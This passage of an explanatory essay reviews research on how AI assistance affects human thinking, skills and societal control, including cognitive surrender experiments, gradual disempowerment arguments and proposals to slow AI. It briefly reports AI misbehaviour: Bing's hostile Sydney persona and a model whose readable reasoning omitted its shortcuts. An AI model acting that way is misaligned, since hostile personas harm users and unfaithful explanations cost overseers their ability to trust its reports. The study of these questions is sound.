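Thinking can also be worth practising because people will need the skill later. Officials, for example, can't properly oversee an AI system if they can't check its work. The document quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, on how hard it is to train people to check AI's work in fields they haven't mastered, when AI itself keeps them from mastering those fields.

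The writer Meghan O'Rourke has a chronic illness that limits her energy and concentration, and at first ChatGPT "restored" her sense of agency by taking on some of her work. But after she gave it her books and taught it to imitate her style, it returned sharp versions of what she had been trying to say, and she began to feel "as if I were somehow now derivative". A very good human ghostwriter could have had the same effect, but few people can afford to hire one for everyday writing such as emails.

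### When the assistant is wrong

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles of this type in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

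In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower.

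People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the figure was 73.2%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

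The 79.8% and 73.2% figures probably overstate how many people gave up thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time. Someone who worked out for herself that the ball cost 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot give the same answer, would count as having surrendered. The 14-point fall is better evidence of harm because it comes from a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

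Consulting the chatbot was also a reasonable choice. When it was right half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51%, which is better than people scored working alone. On these figures, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised the average score, and today's assistants seldom get such puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". It is more troubling that people with the chatbot were more confident, at 77.0% against 65.3%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

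In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but they also did better without the chatbot. Their answers were right 64.2% of the time on the one puzzle that each of them attempted unaided, and 45.5% of the time when the chatbot gave wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 for people who had neither rewards nor feedback. These comparisons are rough because each person did only one unaided puzzle, but they suggest that rewards and feedback improved people's thinking without protecting them from bad advice.

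Feedback of this kind is also rare outside a laboratory, where a person can learn within a second that they got a puzzle wrong. The nurse who takes the manager's job will never find out how she would have fared on the ward.

### When the assistant is gone

These experiments showed people deferring, but they didn't test whether people think less well afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this by taking the assistant away. They recruited 1,222 Americans online, randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-5, and analysed results from 1,058. In two experiments, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants with access to it could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone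 three more problems to do alone. A third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Final three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
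| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, and participants used the assistant for only part of that time.

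The effect of such a short exposure is surprising, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone lost an ability. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen fractions and been shown the right solution after each mistake, while those who copied answers from the AI had practised less. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who cared less about the task may have been more likely to copy.

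Skipping is a weak measure of persistence here because pay didn't depend on right answers, and participants who had just lost a fast assistant had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never struggle don't discover what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. They also measured performance immediately after the assistant was removed, so the effect might fade by the next day.

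Two later studies found similar patterns. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game with AI help finished with about 27 of the 64 discs, against 22 for those without it, but had no reliable advantage once they played alone. Those who did best with help tended to do worse without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Both comparisons may reflect existing differences in ability, because people who find a task hard are more likely to rely on help.

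### When AI help improves later work

AI can also teach. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital, who judged from chest scans whether a growth in the lung was malignant. All attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In the first experiment, half of the trainees studied the cases with scans on which an AI system had outlined the growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed features such as the growth's volume and density. The other half studied the same cases without these additions. Everyone then diagnosed 30 new patients, some with the system's help and some without.

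Among those who worked unaided, trainees from the AI workshop got 71.0% right and the others 67.8%. This small gain came from raising fewer false alarms, not from finding more cancers. The effect was larger in the second experiment. One group used the system for the first 15 patients and then worked without it. On the remaining 15, they got 87.7% right, while people who had worked alone throughout got 77.8%.

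The design is almost the same as Liu et al.'s, but the result is the opposite. He et al. attribute the difference to what the AI gave people. A student who copies "5/12" sees the problem and the answer but not the steps between them. The trainee sees an outlined growth, its measurements and a probability side by side, so she can use each case as a worked example to learn what a dangerous growth looks like. She also has to make the diagnosis herself, knowing that the system is sometimes wrong (it misclassified 5 of the 30 patients).

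The amount of practice matters as well. People without AI could learn fractions by trying them because they saw the correct solution after each mistake. A novice looking at unmarked scans may not know which grey patch to examine, and so learn little from trying. AI may therefore help people more if they can't yet learn from practice, and harm them more if they can.

School trials point in the same direction. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students' practice scores rose by 48%, but that in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor that guided students step by step largely removed this harm.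 The students and the subject were the same in both cases, and only the kind of help differed.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils who got help from an AI tutor called LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those helped by a human tutor. But 17 expert tutors supervised LearnLM and took responsibility for every message. The trial compared AI with good human help, so it can't show how these pupils would have done with no help.

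The effect of relying on AI on people's skill therefore depends on the kind of help they get. People tend to do worse later if they took complete answers to problems they could have practised, and better if the AI showed them how to reach an answer. Companies can build AI that teaches in this way, but a pupil with homework due the next morning may still prefer complete answers.

### Losing a skill and losing control

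Even a lasting loss of skill may not matter much. Sailors who gave up steering by the stars when they got satellite navigation still know where they are and can go where they like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Who's in Charge?* to explain why they don't count all deskilling as disempowerment. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about the world are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill is disempowering on this definition only if she needs the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it.

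A person can also be disempowered without losing any skill. Suppose someone wants to protect a local forest from developers but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the planning office. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it anyway, she has acted against her values, though she could have written a better one herself.

The definition helps separate minor losses from more serious ones in the experiments. Being slow at fractions is a minor loss for most adults, while being unable to recognise bad advice affects the accuracy of one's beliefs. However, the definition looks at one situation at a time, so it leaves out the risk of dependence. The sailor is fine until the satellites fail or their owner switches off the signal. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish their concept from gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over whole societies.

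Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the models mostly looked for signs of *potential* disempowerment, such as a user repeatedly asking whether she is a good person and accepting Claude's answer. The most common severe type was the potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

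About 40% of the conversations in that average were about programming, which carried little risk. Of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the text with few or no changes and came back for the next message. Claude told them which emojis to use and how many hours to wait. In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that users had acted against their values. One group regretted messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

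These percentages are rough. More than 95% of the classifications were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so the models could often confuse "moderate" with "severe". The rate of actual harm is probably an underestimate, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. The study found no case in that week where a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. But it could detect this only if the user noticed and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have shifted may not notice.

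Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, but those in which users showed signs of having acted against their values were rated well below average. So people seem to enjoy some of the conversations that lead to harm, but dislike the harm once they recognise it. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and some of those users may have been right to value a direct answer.

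A company that trained its assistant to maximise such ratings could therefore make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. This gives some reassurance that such training doesn't make the problem much worse, but it also means that the training doesn't remove it.

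### Longer periods and changing ends

Most of this evidence covers minutes or hours. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that experiments such as those of Liu and colleagues don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that students could easily give to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It found that AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics and how much they learned. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the finding depends on how well the comparisons rule out other causes.

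Those students were failing to acquire skills, whereas professionals might lose skills they already have. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors in Poland, who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months after its introduction, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4%. The study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime. By contrast, He and colleagues cite research showing that professional Go players' unaided decisions in tournaments improved after they had studied the moves of AI programs stronger than any human. Go players study those moves to play better alone, while busy doctors use AI to get through the day's patients.

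None of these experiments measured whether people's ends change, which is what Koralus and Ji worry about most. In each one, the researchers set the goal, and every puzzle or scan had a right answer. Sharma and colleagues looked at values, but only within single conversations, and aspiration can take years.

This effect would be hard to measure even with years of data. If the nurse says after five years that she is happy as a manager, she may have found a vocation, or she may have got used to a plan that an assistant made for her. She would be equally satisfied either way, and we can't use her old values to tell which happened if the point of aspiring was to outgrow them.

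If autonomy means being able to examine and revise one's goals, researchers could still study whether relying on AI weakens it. They might give one group of nurses an assistant that recommends careers and another group an assistant that only asks questions. Two years later, they could give each nurse a good reason to doubt her career choice and see whether she can weigh it without asking the assistant.

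## Can a society lose control through choices that each look reasonable?

The nurse could still have good judgement but lose influence if hospitals stopped needing that judgement, like the loan officers whose bank prefers a cheaper score. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to nearly everyone, even if no AI system seized power and nobody intended it. Unlike situational disempowerment, this would be a loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state.

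### Institutions that need people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these institutions cannot run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
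3. AI can replace people in these roles, and competition rewards those who replace them.
4. Those who run the institutions then have less reason to serve people, and strikes and boycotts lose their force.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss in one speeds up losses in the others.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

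In the economy, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. If AI does that work instead, she may still live well on shares or a state allowance, but she can no longer go on strike, and a growing part of the economy's output may go to running AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

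Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could take over the new tasks as well. Much of their argument depends on this, because employers will still need people if people remain better or cheaper at a large share of useful work.

Culture has also depended on people, because songs, recipes and ideologies needed people to pass them on. Some ideas harm those who hold them, but a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create, spread and respond to such material themselves. The early evidence of this is slight. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some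 of which adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who needed their subjects' taxes and military service had to become more responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and kept order with machines would face neither constraint.

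The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income rather than taxes on its citizens' work, and tends to be less accountable to them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give citizens a fairly comfortable life but little political power, an example of relative disempowerment. Norway also has plenty of oil but remains a democracy, probably because its elections and courts were well established before it found the oil. Today's democracies would meet AI with similar institutions, although oil never replaced Norway's workers or police, as AI might.

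### How one loss leads to another

Suppose the bank dismisses its loan officers. They now pay less income tax and the bank pays more tax on its profits, so the government depends more on the bank for revenue and less on them. The bank can spend some of those profits on lobbying against a law that would require humans to make lending decisions, and on advertising that makes automated lending seem normal. Voters are then less likely to demand such a law, and the next bank can dismiss its own loan officers more easily. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

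The government could tax the bank and pay the officers an allowance. They would no longer be short of money, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people are safe from the loss of economic power only as long as the state acts in their interest. This dependence is a cost of redistribution, but it doesn't prove that redistribution would fail. Pensioners already rely on the state for much of their income, and politicians are usually afraid to cut it.

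### Two firms that would both rather not delegate

Competition can push firms into delegating even if their owners dislike the result. Imagine two insurers that each make a profit of 5 while people set their prices. Handing pricing to an AI system saves 1 in wages. Because the system reacts faster, it also takes 3 in profit from a rival that still relies on people. But the owners can no longer follow or easily correct what their company does, and they count that as a loss of 3.

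| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people in charge** | Firm 5, rival 5 | Firm 2, rival 6 |
| **Firm delegates** | Firm 6, rival 2 | Firm 3, rival 3 |

Delegating raises a firm's result from 5 to 6 if its rival keeps people in charge, and from 2 to 3 if its rival also delegates. Each firm therefore does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 5 by keeping people in charge.

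More generally, let $s$ be the saving, $g$ the business that a firm takes from a rival that hasn't delegated, and $c$ the cost of losing control. Delegating is better for each firm, whatever the other does, if $s + g > c$. Both would prefer a world where neither delegates if $c > s$. So the firms are trapped when

$$s < c < s + g.$$

If the system saved each insurer 4 in wages, both would be better off delegating even after counting the loss of control, so there would be no trap. Two firms that watch each other can also hold back from delegating. A firm that delegates gains 1 this year, but if its rival follows, it loses 2 in every later year compared with mutual restraint. Restraint is much harder to keep up among fifty firms, or when a newcomer starts with no human staff.

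Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker. The advantage $g$ would grow as more firms delegated. In the scenario, the companies eventually supply each other in a closed loop, and neither their production nor their sales give them a reason to protect people.

The example assumes that losing control harms the owners. If it harms policyholders instead, through refusals that nobody can explain, the owners will happily delegate and oppose any law that stops them.

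### Rights that do not depend on work

Law, property and votes protect many people employers don't need. A retired woman's vote counts as much as a worker's, and courts enforce the contracts of people who have never had a job. Being needed also did not protect enslaved people in the American South, whose enslavers depended on their labour but gave them no political rights. Dependence on human work is therefore one of several reasons people are treated well, and Kulveit and colleagues may put too much weight on it.

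They could reply that pensioners live among voters who expect to grow old themselves, and that human judges and police officers enforce their rights. Nobody knows how long those rights would last if hardly anyone worked and machines enforced the law. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they could survive in name only. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skill to challenge decisions, and keep their votes and formal authority but not real power. But the paper goes too far in concluding that a challenge becomes impossible. Voters who are hurt by a minister's policies can remove the minister even if they don't understand the software that drafted the policies.

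Another doubt is whether humans would lose power as a species if the AI companies have human shareholders. Those shareholders will collect the profits and can spend them as they like, which might leave a few people extremely powerful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs, but those entrepreneurs were also human. To someone with no shares, rule by shareholders may feel much like rule by machines, but the remedies are different because a government can tax shareholders or break up their companies.

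Some people accept that humans may lose influence but deny that this would be a catastrophe. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a possible "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and authority but keep their legal rights and live alongside AIs without violence. Humans would then resemble immigrants in countries where they cannot vote. Plenty of those immigrants live good lives, but they have little recourse if the voters turn against them. Most could at least go home, an option that disempowered humans would not have.

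### Would people stand by?

The fullest critique comes from a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to scenarios in which AI keeps advancing while people passively lose influence. He argues as follows:

1. These scenarios include feedback that makes the loss worse, but none that slows it down.
2. In the past, people have argued about new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed how they developed.
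3. Countries differ in their laws, welfare systems and politics, so the same technology spreads at different speeds and with different effects.
4. The future of AI is therefore likely to branch, with reversals and sudden breaks, and a smooth slide into powerlessness is improbable.

For the second step, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the Luddites because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects people who rely on the AI industry for their living or have grown attached to AI companions to oppose these workers, so the conflict may set some humans against others. For the third step, he contrasts the European Union's strict AI law and strong welfare states with the largely voluntary approach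 in the United States and the Communist Party's tight control in China.

Predictions can also change what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take control could provoke enough resistance to prevent a takeover. Jedlička calls such a break in social behaviour a "social singularity", which could come before any technical breakthrough.

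His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. His clearest example of a model that assumes "no external disruptions" comes from other researchers, and Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, and they suggest how. But they say little about revolt, except that AI-equipped security forces might prevent it. They also expect the loss to be global, and the differences between countries are a good reason to doubt that. They answer that countries which held back would lose out to competitors, as the insurer that keeps people in charge does.

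The historical cases show that people resist, but not that they win. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on AI, but they had bargaining power because the studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of power to fade. Resistance may therefore work best early on. Jedlička also concedes that failed unrest can strengthen those in power, that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before being interrupted, and that humans could still lose control permanently. His critique gives good reason to doubt any single forecast, but it does not show how likely a permanent loss is.

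### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Suppose none of these fears comes true and automated institutions serve people well. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 paper, argues that people could still have a legitimate complaint. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. His argument about public decisions is short:

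1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. It is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher separates this concern from the familiar one about secret data collection. Even if a tax office told everyone exactly what data it held, its way of choosing whom to investigate might be too complex for anyone to follow. He compares this to Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Books may sit beside kettles, and workers can find nothing without the system's directions. They know the arrangement is efficient, but they cannot follow how it works. That may be acceptable in a warehouse. But Danaher thinks a state that coerces its citizens owes them more, including a chance to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they need not understand every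 line of code.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on procedure as well as results. If only results counted, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. But he thinks results still matter, since an algorithm may catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss, and might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. He therefore doubts that societies should simply block such systems. He also doubts that they could, because people rely on the underlying technology every day.

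One objection is that human government is hard to follow too. Few citizens understand the tax code or a central bank's forecasts. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity takes away legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On that view, a tax office might legitimately use a system that nobody fully understood if the office still gave people adequate reasons and a fair appeal. The paper also questions whether such obligations apply to an algorithm as they do to a human ruler, but the officials who choose to use one would still have obligations to the public.

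Language models also weaken Danaher's second premise, because they can explain a decision in ordinary words and answer questions about it. But the explanation has to be true, and Google's penalised model wrote readable reasoning that left out many of its shortcuts.

### Can delegation be undone?

People constantly delegate without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, other options and institutions that can change the arrangement. They distinguish people's current influence from the likelihood of losing it permanently, and argue that a claim of permanent loss needs separate evidence.

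One way to get such evidence is to estimate how long it would take to reverse a particular delegation. Suppose a bank cuts its loan officers from 200 to 20, and each officer can train two newcomers a year. It would have 60 officers after one year and 180 after two, and could pass 200 in the third. If it had kept only two officers, it would not pass 200 until the fifth year, and if it had kept none, it would have nobody to train newcomers. A regulator could also have the bank switch off its AI system for a week to see whether it could still make loans.

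Skills may disappear before AI can fully replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and students to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon take over, which makes replacement more likely and harder to undo.

They also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. If a government set a target for human decisions, a clerk could approve 400 automated recommendations an hour without reading them, and each approval would count towards the target.

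### What labour's share of income can show

Labour's share of income is easier to find because governments already publish it. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929. The share was 49.5% in 1929, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, so it can be this low without AI.

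The recent decline also began long before today's AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a somewhat different measure, on which the share stayed around 63% for much of the postwar period and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. After the pandemic, the share fell to 1.6 percentage points below its previous level, in a pattern much like earlier recoveries. The sustained fall conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' description of labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century. S&P Global (2026) reports that economists often blame globalisation and the market power of very large companies for the decline, and GDN Online adds the weakening of trade unions.

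AI could still have contributed to the fall in labour's share. The New York researchers found that the share fell within industries, rather than because of a shift towards industries where workers receive less of the income. AI could lower the share within an industry by replacing some of its staff, and the researchers' comparison of industries stops in 2024. AI could also lower the share without replacing anyone, if companies that sell chips and computing power made huge profits from the boom. To separate these causes, economists would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

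Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68% while corporate profits after tax grew by 113%, according to *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Income is also only a rough guide to influence. If a well-paid loan officer approves whatever the system recommends, her salary still counts towards labour's share, even though she no longer decides anything.

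## Would slowing down protect human agency?

A bank that has kept only two of its 200 loan officers may need about five years to rebuild its staff, so it seems wise for banks to replace loan officers with AI slowly, or to wait until somebody knows what the bank would lose. Many critics of AI give whole societies similar advice. People who want to slow AI down may mean slowing research, the release of new models, adoption by institutions, or the individual decisions that people make with AI. A country can slow one of these without slowing the rest, and slowing each one affects people's agency differently.

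### Research, release, adoption and single decisions

The best-known proposals for slowing down concern research. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. The letter was partly about agency. Its signatories asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, and argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions.

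The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has more than 70,000 signatories. It concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it lists disempowerment, loss of freedom and extinction among the dangers. The signatories want a prohibition on developing such AI. They would lift it only if scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed safely and keep control, and there was "strong public buy-in", as the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* explains.

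The 2023 pause could have ended after six months even if no one had learned anything. The 2025 statement sets conditions instead of a date, and one of them, public buy-in, gives the public a say. But it leaves open who would certify the scientific consensus and how anyone would recognise buy-in. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* mentions the organisers' own poll, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That is a large majority, but answering a poll involves none of the discussion that deliberation requires.

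Others would let research continue at a chosen speed, which they call pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. It reports that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support work on the necessary tools. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, joined the call in September 2026. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It has also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

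Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and then has to wait before starting work on the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. Fourteen days is enough for engineers to run useful tests, but hardly enough for a legislature to arrange a hearing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the US Congress, would slow the release of AI models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also cover research, by letting a federal agency make companies limit how fast capabilities grow and keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues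 point out that the agency could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

Testing models before companies use them internally is important for agency. If a law delays only public release, a company can keep using its strongest models itself, and its staff will pull further ahead of everyone else.

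Adoption can be slowed without limiting the AI models themselves. In 2019 San Francisco banned its city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Departments that wanted other surveillance technology had to explain it at a public hearing and get the elected board's approval. Residents could therefore ask what a camera was for before it went up. In 2024 voters loosened the rules and let the police use new tools for a year before submitting them for approval.

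Designers can also slow a single decision. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who had an AI system's help choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to choose before they saw its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation at once. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, so a company competing for users has little reason to add such pauses. The pauses also helped people more if they enjoyed hard thinking.

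This kind of pause directly prompts deliberation, because the person starts thinking before she has an answer to copy. Slower research, release and adoption only give people time to deliberate, and they may use that time for something else.

### Rules that arrive late

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal letter on Church teaching, Pope Leo XIV (2026) makes a political argument that critics can use in favour of slowing down. He uses the term "technocratic paradigm", which his predecessor Francis made prominent in 2015, for the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. In one heading he calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", but he worries that norms and institutions lag behind technology. He concludes that politics must keep room for communities to ask questions.

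This conclusion makes sense because somebody makes the decisions during the lag anyway. If a hospital installs a triage system before rules for it exist, the vendor and the finance director have already chosen the system's goal, probably on the basis of cost. Leo's list of social principles also includes subsidiarity, the idea that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have taken a similar view of the American states. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", so that states can adopt stricter ones.

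One can accept all this without wanting to slow technology down, because governments could also close the gap by making rules faster. Taking time to ask questions can also take a choice away from people. If a town spends two years questioning a hospital's new scanner, it decides for patients that they will go without it during that time.

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why rules tend to come late. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust from unsealed roads.

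Collingridge's dilemma counts against simply waiting, though people often cite it in support of caution. If a technology's effects appear only when people use it, a society that withholds it for a year learns little about what it does to them. Collingridge recommended making choices whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

An invented example shows the difference. Looking five years ahead, a city is considering software that decides benefit claims in its ten offices. The software has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it brings a gain of 10 for each year of full use. Otherwise it is bad and brings a loss of 20 a year. Any harm becomes clear after one year of use, but if the city has dismissed all its caseworkers, it needs two more years to return to using them.

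| Policy | Result if good | Result if bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 50 | −60 | 17 |
| Wait a year, then adopt everywhere | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Try one office for a year, then decide | 41 | −2 | 28.1 |

Waiting does worst because the city gives up a year of possible gains and learns nothing. The trial does best because the city would see any harm while nine offices still have their caseworkers. If the city could bring its caseworkers back immediately, adopting the software everywhere would average 29, slightly better than the trial. So the advantage of going slowly depends on how hard the change would be to reverse.

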